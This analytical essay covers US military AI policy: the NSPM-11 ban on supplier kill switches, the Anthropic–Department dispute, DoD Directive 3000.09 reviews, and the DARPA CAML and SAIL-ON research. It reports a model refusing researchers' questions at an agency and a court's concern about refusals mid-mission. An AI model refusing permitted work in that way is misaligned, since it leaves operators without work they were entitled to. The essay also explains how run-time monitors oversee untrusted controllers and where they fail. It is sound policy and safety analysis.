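In June 2026, the White House ruled out letting suppliers stop AI systems that troops depend on. Its memorandum NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also orders the update of the directive and calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", defining steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives.

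The grammar leaves it unclear whether approval could also permit a supplier to disable a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) indicates that it could, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". The difference would matter if a supplier discovered a dangerous fault in a model already in use. Under the stricter reading, the supplier should not even have the means to suspend the model, so the Department would have to suspend it after a warning.

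Agencies may enforce the ban "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a company to use a switch but leaves the switch in place, so running a copy of the model on government computers that the supplier can't reach is more reliable. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must direct the termination of its contracts as far as the law permits, with waivers of up to a year for necessary work.

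The White House justifies the ban by saying that earlier administrations had allowed "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and that the military needs a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime. The memorandum also refers repeatedly to preserving the chain of command. Another argument for the ban is technical, since an enemy could steal or imitate the credentials for a supplier's remote switch. The directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon, so a supplier's permission would not satisfy the terminate-or-ask rule.

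### The dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 names no company, but it followed a public dispute between the Department and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

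Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Department that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The proposals resemble the "reliable" principle's requirement that uses be well defined, except that here the company was defining them.

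The Department's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the government then designated the company a supply chain risk.

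A company that knows how its model fails may be right that the model isn't fit for a certain job, and a military may also be right not to let a company decide which lawful missions its forces can carry out. The Department could have kept the decision within the chain of command by accepting Anthropic's technical judgment and writing the same limits into its own orders. But Anthropic would then have had no assurance that the limits would last.

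### Whether Anthropic had a switch at all

The Department's original risk assessment relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to Claude after deployment. In a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no such access, could not see how the military used Claude and had no "kill switch". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found this undisputed. The limits on the Department's use were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, such as shutting Claude down if an officer broke them.

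The government then relied more on what Anthropic might do in future. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer suggested that Anthropic could manipulate a software update, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Judge Lin asked why someone who questioned "the way things work" should be suspected of building in a kill switch. Anthropic replied in its filing that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

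Testing can catch an update that breaks something obvious, but hundreds of trials could miss a rare refusal. Judge Gregory Katsas raised a version of this worry at the appeals court in May. He suggested setting aside the talk of a real-time kill switch, because the government was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Axios adds that opacity is not unique to Claude, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic therefore does little to reduce unpredictability, although it might reduce the risk of refusals if another supplier trains its model to refuse less.

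The courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the defense procurement statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access after deployment.

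Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

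The evidence is weaker than the Department's concern would suggest. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The claim about an operation is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Still, a refusal during a mission could clearly lead to deaths, and the majority only had to find the Department's concern reasonable.

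Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. According to Mondaq, the ruling means that even ordinary safety guardrails can count as "manipulation" if they risk disrupting functions the government needs. A supplier that trains a model to stop in situations the supplier considers unsafe could therefore face exclusion, even if the stop fits the governable principle. The safest course for a supplier is to get the Department's agreement before deployment on when the model should stop.

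## What the clauses asked of research, and which programs answered

An agreement about when a system should stop is useful only if engineers can build a system that recognizes those moments. Both versions of Directive 3000.09 make a senior official responsible for setting priorities for developing new methods, which implies that some of the methods needed are still missing.

### What the directive assigns

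Under the 2023 directive, that official is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Department of Defense makes the under secretary responsible for overseeing:

- research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new methods of testing and verification
- minimum thresholds of risk and reliability
- "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI

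The under secretary also works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on testable requirements for the five AI principles. That officer separately issues guidance on what counts as a testable requirement for AI.

The governable principle shows why writing testable requirements takes research. Nobody can test "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" as written. A testable version for a drone might require it to warn its crew within two seconds, in at least 95 of 100 trials, when the picture is too dark to tell a truck from a bus. Before officials can write that requirement, someone has to find out whether any software can meet it and how to score the trials fairly.

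The 2012 directive was less demanding. It made the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, a post later split in two, responsible for research priorities. Its wording was almost the same as the 2023 directive's and already included new methods of testing and verification, but it mentioned neither minimum thresholds nor testable requirements. It was firmer in one respect, since the under secretary had to oversee the "establishment and enforcement" of standards for testing, safety and reliability, while the 2023 directive requires oversight only of their establishment.

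Under the 2023 directive, the under secretary also helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development. The same official therefore oversees the thresholds and votes on weapons that should meet them. This could make the reviews better informed, but it also gives the official a reason to avoid a threshold that a favored weapon would miss.

Neither version specifies a budget, a deadline or a research program. An under secretary could comply by approving a list of priorities, even if nobody then did the work. It is therefore much easier to show that a program does work needed to meet the directive than to show that the directive led to the program.

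### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove that a complicated controller is safe. A simple monitor checks the controller as it runs and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the system crosses a safety limit.

Suppose a neural network drives an unmanned truck toward a wall. The arrangement has five parts:

1. The untrusted controller is the neural network, which may do anything the truck is physically capable of.
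2. The safety boundary is the wall, which the truck must not reach.
3. The monitor measures the truck's speed and its distance from the wall ten times a second.
4. The switching condition is a minimum distance, which depends on the speed. If the truck is any closer, the monitor takes control away from the network.
5. The trusted fallback applies the brakes fully until the truck stops.

The minimum distance has to cover the worst thing the network could do before the brakes work. If the truck is moving at speed *v*, can accelerate at *a* and can brake at *b*, and if *T* seconds may pass between one measurement and effective braking, the distance is

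*D* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b* + *e*

The first two terms are the distance the truck covers during the delay if the network accelerates as hard as it can. The third is the braking distance from the higher speed, and *e* allows for error in the position reading.

Suppose the truck is moving at 20 meters per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 5 m/s² and a position error of 2 meters. The truck could travel 10.25 meters during the delay and reach 21 meters per second. It would then need 44.1 meters to stop. With the 2 meters for error, the monitor must take over about 56 meters from the wall. At half the initial speed, about 19 meters is enough.

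As with other monitors that check a fixed limit, the cause of the misbehavior doesn't matter, provided the monitor, sensors and brakes work as assumed. Engineers can thoroughly verify those few parts, but not the network.

But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a monitor still set for a dry road will take over at 56 meters, and in the worst case the truck will hit the wall at about 14.5 meters per second, or 52 km/h. A monitor designed for wet roads would take over at about 100 meters, so it would interrupt many approaches that are safe in dry weather.

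Even at one meter per second, the formula gives a minimum distance of about 3 meters, mostly because of the position error, so the truck could never back up to a loading dock. Engineers would need a better position sensor or a limit on how hard the network can accelerate near walls.

### Assured Autonomy and the X-62A flights

The US Air Force has used this idea on F-16 fighters since 2014. Their automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't reacted by the last safe moment, the system levels the wings and pulls up. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may have passed out in a hard turn.

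DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in 2017 to bring similar protection to machines with learned parts. The program sought evidence of safety from design work and from monitoring during operation. In one test problem, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centerline. Run-time assurance suits this problem because the edge of the pavement is a fixed boundary and stopping is a safe fallback.

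Air Combat Evolution, another DARPA program, put learned software in control of a fighter. When experimental software flies the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, the aircraft's conventional flight systems enforce limits and safety pilots aboard can take back control. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September, the software flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA and the Air Force announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but didn't disclose which aircraft won.

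The flights demonstrated that a learned controller can maneuver close to another aircraft within a protected setup, but they don't establish a low failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and needed no intervention, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 13 percent per flight. Because the software changed so much between flights, there is less evidence about any one version. The flights also tested only flying, since the software had no live weapons and didn't decide whom to attack.

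### Why a monitor can stop a collision but not a misidentification

A truck approaches a wall gradually, so a monitor can measure the distance and act while there is still room to stop. Misidentifying a target gives no such gradual warning, because a classifier can label a bus a missile launcher in a single frame, when its speed, height and position may all be normal.

The monitor would also need its own way to tell a bus from a launcher. If engineers had a simple, trustworthy method for that, they could use it in the weapon instead of the untrusted classifier. A second learned classifier could make the same mistakes as the first.

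A trusted fallback usually exists, since the weapon can hold its fire, but run-time assurance also needs a reliable condition for switching to it. The directive's limits on time and area provide one, because a monitor can calculate whether a munition will reach its target before the deadline or inside the permitted zone. The monitor can keep an error within the zone, but it has no reliable way to tell whether the object there is the right target. For that, the system would need to detect its own weaknesses or changes in the world around it. Two DARPA programs from 2019 tried to develop these abilities.

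### Competency-Aware Machine Learning

DARPA (2019) announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) on January 31. The agency was concerned that changes in weather or lighting can make an autonomous system much less competent without its human partners knowing. According to the announcement, learning systems of the time could not communicate how they were approaching a task, how complete their training was, what might affect them or how likely they were to succeed. DARPA wanted operators to have this information when choosing a machine for a mission and deciding how much autonomy to grant it.

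Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reports that DARPA's CAML program was to spend three years on research and one on demonstrations. The companies would begin with machines and tasks of their own choosing and finish on government platforms. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* adds that DARPA wanted methods that would work for many kinds of machine learning, not solutions handcrafted for one application. DARPA planned to score the accuracy of a machine's reports about itself, not how people perceived them. A system could therefore score well with a report that was true but too slow or confusing for a crew under fire, although the directive separately requires displays that trained operators can readily understand.

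BAE Systems, one of the contractors, developed software called MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports that MindfuL's first release could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a later test on a simulated self-driving car.

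The car used a neural network to estimate its distance from obstacles, and it had to maneuver if one was within 8 meters. The researchers used a simulator to generate 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. BAE's software then learned which conditions affected the network's performance. It also grouped similar patterns of activity inside the network, which the researchers call strategies.

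Matching conditions to strategies gives the software a second way to detect trouble. Suppose the network normally uses strategy 1 in the dark and strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 at night, it is probably processing the image incorrectly, even if its distance estimate looks plausible. The software can raise this warning without a separate measurement of the true distance.

DARPA had the contractors specify how to check claims like these. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a paper on machine self-confidence, lists four measures from the program. BAE's results on them, from the second year of the work, were:

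| Measure | What it asks | BAE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Has the system identified everything that affects its competence? | Above 95 percent |
| Correctness | Is the effect of each influence known? | 90 percent when predicting a single strategy, 100 percent when predicting the likely mix |
| Fidelity | Are the predicted levels of competence accurate? | 80 percent using a few combinations of conditions, 99 percent using all the detail |
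| Reliability | Does the system keep to its stated level of competence? | No figure |

These are BAE's own figures, and the coverage score can't include conditions that nobody simulated, such as mud on the lens. Planer and Sierchio don't say whether they scored the software on images used to train the network. They give an example of a requirement, that the car must detect 99 percent of obstacles in time when it is sunny, but they don't report how often the car met it, which is the missing figure that matters most to a commander.

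The 99 percent for fidelity is also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated it with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the software forecasts a 90 percent chance of success, the score is 0.01 (0.1²) if the network succeeds and 0.81 (0.9²) if it fails. A lower score is better, so BAE must have converted it, perhaps by subtracting it from 1. On that conversion, if the network failed on 1 image in 100, software that always forecast certain success would also score 99 percent, even though it would never warn of a failure.

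*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* raises the broader problem that a machine's confidence in itself is not evidence of competence. A poor system could overrate itself, as people with little skill often do. Judging the machine against a standard set by people helps, but if it estimates its chances of success from a flawed model of the task, it may report high confidence precisely when that model is wrong. A drone that mistakes a plywood tank for a real one in clear daylight could truthfully report that it is very good at recognizing tanks in those conditions.

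CAML's approach thus suits failures that follow from conditions people can name, such as darkness or snow. It could turn a vague warning about the reliable principle's "defined uses" into a live signal that the system is operating outside them. It offers much less against an enemy who keeps the conditions normal and changes only the object.

### SAIL-ON and changes nobody announced

The Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty program (SAIL-ON) dealt with changes in the world that a system's designers had not planned for. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* gives surprise moves by an adversary, changeable weather and unfamiliar terrain as examples. ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) quotes the program manager, Ted Senator, as saying that an AI system has to recognize that the world has changed, work out how, adapt its response and then update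 its model of the world.

The solicitation, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates "implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. For example, a poker program may rely on the unwritten assumption that sevens are ordinary cards. Making sevens wild violates that assumption, and the program's long experience may then make it play worse than a beginner who was told about the change.

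DARPA thought that earlier researchers had tested their solutions too gently, because the people who designed a solution often designed the surprises used to test it. It therefore had some teams build "novelty generators", programs that introduce changes into a game or other setting, while other teams built the agents that had to cope with those changes. A government group would check the results. Any bidder who wanted to do both had to explain how its agent would gain no advantage from its own generator. DARPA preferred generators that made unpredictable changes to ones that picked from a long prepared list.

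This design partly addresses the weakness of tests that use planted faults, because the agent's designers didn't know what changes to expect. But someone still had to write the generator, so the tests could cover only the kinds of change its author could imagine.

The teams sorted novelties into eight levels according to what had changed: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that they later graded each level as easy, medium or hard. DARPA wanted separate measures of whether an agent identified a change and how well it acted afterward, plotted against the number of examples it had encountered. An agent that notices the wild sevens after three hands of poker is much better than one that needs 300.

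### The Monopoly results

Monopoly was one of the test games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that outperformed its competitors on most measures in an independent evaluation. Each trial was 100 games against three simple computer opponents. At some point the evaluators changed something, such as the rent on a hotel or the order of the properties, and kept the change for the remaining games. They kept the list of possible changes secret from the team.

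The agent looked only one move ahead. It estimated the value of each possible position from its property, the rents it expected to collect and pay, and its chance of completing a set. It recorded quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, compared them with what happened, and updated its calculations when they changed, so it could adapt easily without retraining.

Before any change, the agent won about 76 percent of its games, compared with 64 percent for the next best team. The evaluators then tested three types of novelty: new classes, such as a new kind of property or action; changed attributes, such as a different mortgage rate; and changed representations, such as properties put in different places or color sets. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change.

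| Type of change | Trials with a correct detection (easy / medium / hard) | Games won after the change (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New class | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| Changed attribute | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
| Changed representation | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

Detection was best for changed attributes, probably because the agent was already tracking many of those numbers. It was much worse when the structure of the game changed. Even the best agent in the comparison missed a new class of thing, or had already raised a false alarm, in more than half the trials.

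How often the agent detected a change had little to do with how well it played afterward. After hard changes of representation, it won 82 percent of its games, more than before the change, although it had correctly detected the change in only 32 percent of trials. After hard new classes were introduced, it detected the change more often but won only 29 percent of its games, while the best competitor won 43 percent.

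For a weapon, both patterns would be a problem. If a drone copes with a change without detecting it, its crew has no reason to watch it more closely, and it may later stop coping. A drone that detects the change but then performs badly has failed to adapt and needs a cut-off. The published results also don't include how many games passed before each detection. That number matters because an agent can lose 20 games of Monopoly and learn from them, but a weapon that needs 20 wrong engagements to notice a new kind of civilian vehicle would have failed.

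These results date from 2021, partway through the program, and they come from a board game with a complete record of the score. DARPA had planned to end the program with a military test. In the first phase, the government group would compare possible applications so that DARPA could select one. The group would then build a generator of novelties for that application in the second phase and run the evaluation in the third. The three phases would take 42 months. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, took up part of this work, mainly at a Navy research center in San Diego. They matched the program's types of novelty to situations that military forces might face, so that researchers could apply the laboratory measures of detection and adaptation to them. In February 2023, they still described the experiments in the relevant military environments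 as future work.

### After the two programs ended

DARPA lists both programs as complete and no longer maintains their pages. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) published a summary of each, *CAML* (2023) and *SAIL-ON*. The summaries are evidence that some of the programs' intended users were interested, but not that any weapon uses the methods. A program office that wanted to adopt them would still have to show that they work on its own sensors and targets.

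DARPA has since turned to deliberate attacks on AI. Its fiscal year 2025 solicitation for a program called SABER concerns the robustness of AI on the battlefield. DARPA limits the program to models that interpret data, such as image classifiers, because it expects near-term military systems to use them widely. SABER is closer than SAIL-ON to the directive's "adaptive adversaries" because research on attacks starts with an opponent who is trying to make the model fail, whereas SAIL-ON's agents had to cope with a changed world, such as an altered Monopoly board. It is unclear whether DARPA regards SABER as a continuation of either earlier program.

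### Whether the policy caused the research

The programs closely match the policy, which might suggest that one led to the other. CAML would help a crew know when a system was outside its competence, and SAIL-ON would help the system detect what its designers had not foreseen. The governable principle requires almost the same thing.

The CAML and SAIL-ON programs could not have been responses to the adopted "governable" principle, because DARPA solicited proposals for them in February and March 2019. The Defense Innovation Board didn't vote on its proposed principles until October 2019, and the Department adopted its version in February 2020. The Board was already consulting experts when DARPA designed the programs, so ideas could have passed between the Board and DARPA in either direction. Advisers may ask for an ability to detect unintended consequences partly because they have heard that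 researchers are working on one.

The 2012 directive preceded DARPA's SAIL-ON solicitation and had called for research priorities and new methods of testing. DARPA answers to the official responsible for defense research, so the directive could plausibly have influenced the agency. Yet the solicitation doesn't cite the directive. The omission is significant because the solicitation's section on administrative and national policy requirements covers many other rules, from research on human subjects to electronic invoices. DARPA told bidders that it would judge them on technical merit, relevance to the agency's mission and realistic costs, but did not list compliance with the policy on autonomous weapons as a criterion.

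DARPA gives a different reason for the program. Military operations are full of novel situations, and AI was increasingly used in them even though it handled novelty badly. The solicitation traces the problem back through decades of research. Expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists, were brittle and expensive to update. Deep learning could be thrown off by changes too small for a person to notice, and champion game-playing programs had trained on games whose rules never changed. Makers of self-driving cars also had trouble with novelty, and the problem would have justified the research even if the Department had never written a policy on autonomous weapons.

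The Intelligence Community News summary of the CAML solicitation also doesn't mention the directive. It gives trust and better teamwork between people and machines as the reasons for the program. The summary is weaker evidence than the SAIL-ON document because it could easily have left out a citation.

SAIL-ON's goals suggest, even more than its citations do, that it was not designed to satisfy the directive. The terminate-or-ask rule requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to stop or consult its operator, but SAIL-ON called for an agent that would change its own behavior and carry on. An agent that revises its model of the world mid-mission could enter untested states. Someone designing a program to satisfy the directive would probably have put detection and safe stopping first, and treated adaptation with suspicion. CAML fits the policy better because its reports would leave the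 decision about autonomy with the operator.

The directive may have shaped what officials considered important even if they didn't cite it. Program managers may have known that senior reviewers would ask how a weapon behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and funded work that would help answer that question. But this influence would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary military experience, since an officer who has lost a drone in a sandstorm would want one that recognizes sandstorms even without a directive.

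The policy and the programs probably responded to the same weakness in the technology. Operational and technical needs are enough to explain both programs, and the directive alone wouldn't explain a program about adapting to new rules in Monopoly. The policy may still have made the results more valuable, since officials who must set testable requirements need measures such as coverage and detection accuracy.

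ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) has a much clearer link to the policy. DARPA launched the program in 2024 to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA says the Department's 2022 responsible AI strategy guides the benchmarks, and its program description lists the five principles, including governable, which is direct evidence that the principles shaped what the researchers set out to measure. If a benchmark succeeds, the under secretary and the AI chief could also use it to write the testable requirements that the 2023 directive told them to produce, although the Department would still have to decide what score a weapon must reach.

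## How far the requirements are enforced

A required score is useful only if someone can reject a weapon that falls short of it. Within the Department, that power belongs mainly to four senior officials, who must approve certain autonomous weapons before the Department develops or fields them.

### The update due in September 2026

The officials work from the 2023 directive, which should already have been revised. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Department 90 days to update it, so a new version was due by September 3. None was public by December 2, although the Department could have finished one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can't tell whether the clauses on failure, termination, deactivation and the AI principles have changed.

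The memorandum contains only hints about what the update will say. The White House wants it to account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing. It doesn't mention senior review, which officials could treat as either an unnecessary barrier or part of the required rigor.

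The memorandum requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than the 2020 principles, in which the "reliable" principle requires testing only within defined uses. If the Department copied the newer definition into the directive, a drone boat meant for daylight would need some trials at night.

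If officials ever put numbers on "sufficient confidence" or "acceptable levels", they could do it in a document that the public can't read. A classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same day as the new directive. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due a month later, and the White House was to review them before any publication.

A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning about the dangers of a hurried update. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after even one incident. An enemy would therefore have a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. This is a good argument for testing against adaptive adversaries, because the enemy in Gallego's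 example aims to make the weapon attack the wrong target and may not care whether its own forces survive.

Gallego asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, whether the Department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on such weapons, had staff assigned to civilian harm issues. He wanted answers by June 26, but no public reply is known.

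### Who approves a weapon, and at what point

The 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve any non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Any one of the three can block the weapon at either stage.

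Formal development begins fairly late, usually after engineers have completed a preliminary design. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it's still a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

The Department of Defense gives the officials a separate list of things to verify at each stage. These are the items that bear most directly on failure:

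| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in general | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures to minimize them are in place |
| Limits on an engagement | The design follows the terminate-or-ask rule | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate item |
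| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials assess reliability in realistic conditions |
| Faults found later | No separate item | Monitoring is in place, and trials have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Stopping the system | No separate item | Operators have clear procedures to deactivate functions |

At both stages the officials also check for a legal review and, if the weapon contains AI, for consistency with the five principles.

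The item on testing before fielding requires trials to "assess" reliability, but no clause requires the result to reach a particular level. A weapon with poor reliability could therefore satisfy the item if the trials measured that reliability well. The officials could still refuse the weapon, and the item on failures in general would give them grounds, but they would be relying on their own judgment of what is good enough.

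The two lists also leave a gap for weapons that the Department buys ready-made. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Department will develop and then field, which implies that a finished commercial drone needs only the second review. Then no senior official has a specific duty to verify that the drone follows the terminate-or-ask rule, because the rule appears only on the first list. The program office must still follow the rule, but it would be checking its own purchase.

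A weapon that changes substantially after approval needs a new review, but this rule is hard to apply to machine-learning software. Suppose that each of 20 updates changes the answer of a weapon's image classifier on 2 percent of images. No single update looks substantial, but the last version could disagree with the first on as many as 40 percent. The directive rightly uses the approved version as the baseline for comparison, but no clause assigns anyone to keep that version and test new ones against it.

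### Weapons that skip the review

The 2023 directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

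The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is broader than the one for crewed ships and bases. A weapon that defends a crewed ship qualifies only if it is used for local defense and intercepts attacks that leave very little time or arrive in large numbers. The clause on unmanned vessels contains neither condition. Read literally, it would let a supervised gun on a drone boat skip the review even if it fired at a slow and distant vessel, as long as it was defending the boat. This is odd, because the best reason for exempting defensive weapons is that a crew may die while waiting for permission to fire, and a drone boat has no crew. The exemption will cover more weapons as the Department buys more unmanned craft.

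Both defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, but materiel can have people inside it, like the British Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 with two men aboard. A supervised missile defense like Patriot would probably be exempt from senior review today, even though Patriot's failures are the best-known argument for having a policy.

It is also unclear who decides that a weapon is exempt. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the Department's guidance requires a written record of the decision. A working group of officials from the policy, research, legal, testing and AI offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. A service that wrongly classifies its own drone as semi-autonomous could therefore proceed without senior review. Tan complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. As a result, two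 offices could classify the same drone differently, and only one would submit it for review.

An exempt weapon must still meet the rest of the directive, including the rules on testing, the terminate-or-ask rule and the requirement for human judgment. Combatant commanders must also get approval before using it outside its exemption. For example, the exemption for a ship's automatic defenses would not cover using them to hunt for boats along a coast.

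### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch has criticized this provision, and there is reason to, since the directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to review the weapon afterward. Even NSPM-11 limits its exceptions for AI suppliers to a year and requires agencies to report them to the White House within 30 days.

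The waiver removes the need for the approvals and the two lists of checks, but not the duties that other parts of the directive place on the services. A weapon with a waiver must still go through realistic testing, follow the terminate-or-ask rule and have a legal review. However, the waiver removes the outside check on whether the service has done these things properly.

There is a serious case for some kind of waiver. Suppose drones kill four soldiers a month at a remote base, and an unsupervised interceptor would prevent half of those deaths. During a six-month review, 12 soldiers would die whom the interceptor would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance the interceptor has a fault that would kill 40 people and that the review would find. Skipping the review would then cause 2 deaths on average, so the waiver is clearly worth granting. But if the same fault could bring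 down an airliner with 300 people aboard, the average rises to 15 deaths and the waiver is a mistake.

The answer depends on how bad a failure could be, which is part of what the skipped review would have examined. A waiver that expired after six months would avoid most of this problem, because the interceptor could go to the base at once and officials could complete their review while it was there.

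### What outsiders can learn about the reviews

The directive doesn't require the Department to publish its approvals, refusals, exemptions or waivers. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how often officials reject a weapon. Human Rights Watch also criticizes this secrecy.

Congress is entitled to somewhat more information than the public. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports to the committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Department does not have to release these reports to anyone else.

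Some secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew which weapons the officials had approved, for what targets and within what limits, could use that information to design decoys. But an enemy would learn very little from totals alone, for example that the Department had approved nine weapons, refused two and waived the review for one.

Scharre views the directive as guidance to the Department's own components. That suggests another defense for not disclosing how the Department applies it, since organizations don't normally publish such details about their internal rules. But American diplomats also rely on the directive at the United Nations to reassure other countries, and the United States should expect those countries to ask whether it follows its own policy.

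Even full figures would be hard to interpret, because a record of no refusals could mean either that the officials approve everything or that the services drop weak candidates before submitting them.

### The GAO review of ten AI projects

The best public evidence about enforcement concerns the Department's AI in general. GAO, the congressional auditor, published *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. The report, requested by a Senate committee, examines "Responsible AI", the Department's name for how it puts the five ethical principles into practice.

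The Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets of responsible AI in a May 2021 memorandum. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. In 2022 the Department turned them into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, with 64 lines of effort for its offices.

The 2021 memorandum doesn't have the force of a department instruction. However, the 2023 directive requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan, and the officials who conduct senior review must check this. A team building an autonomous weapon therefore can't treat the tenets as advice, though a team building software to sort satellite images perhaps can.

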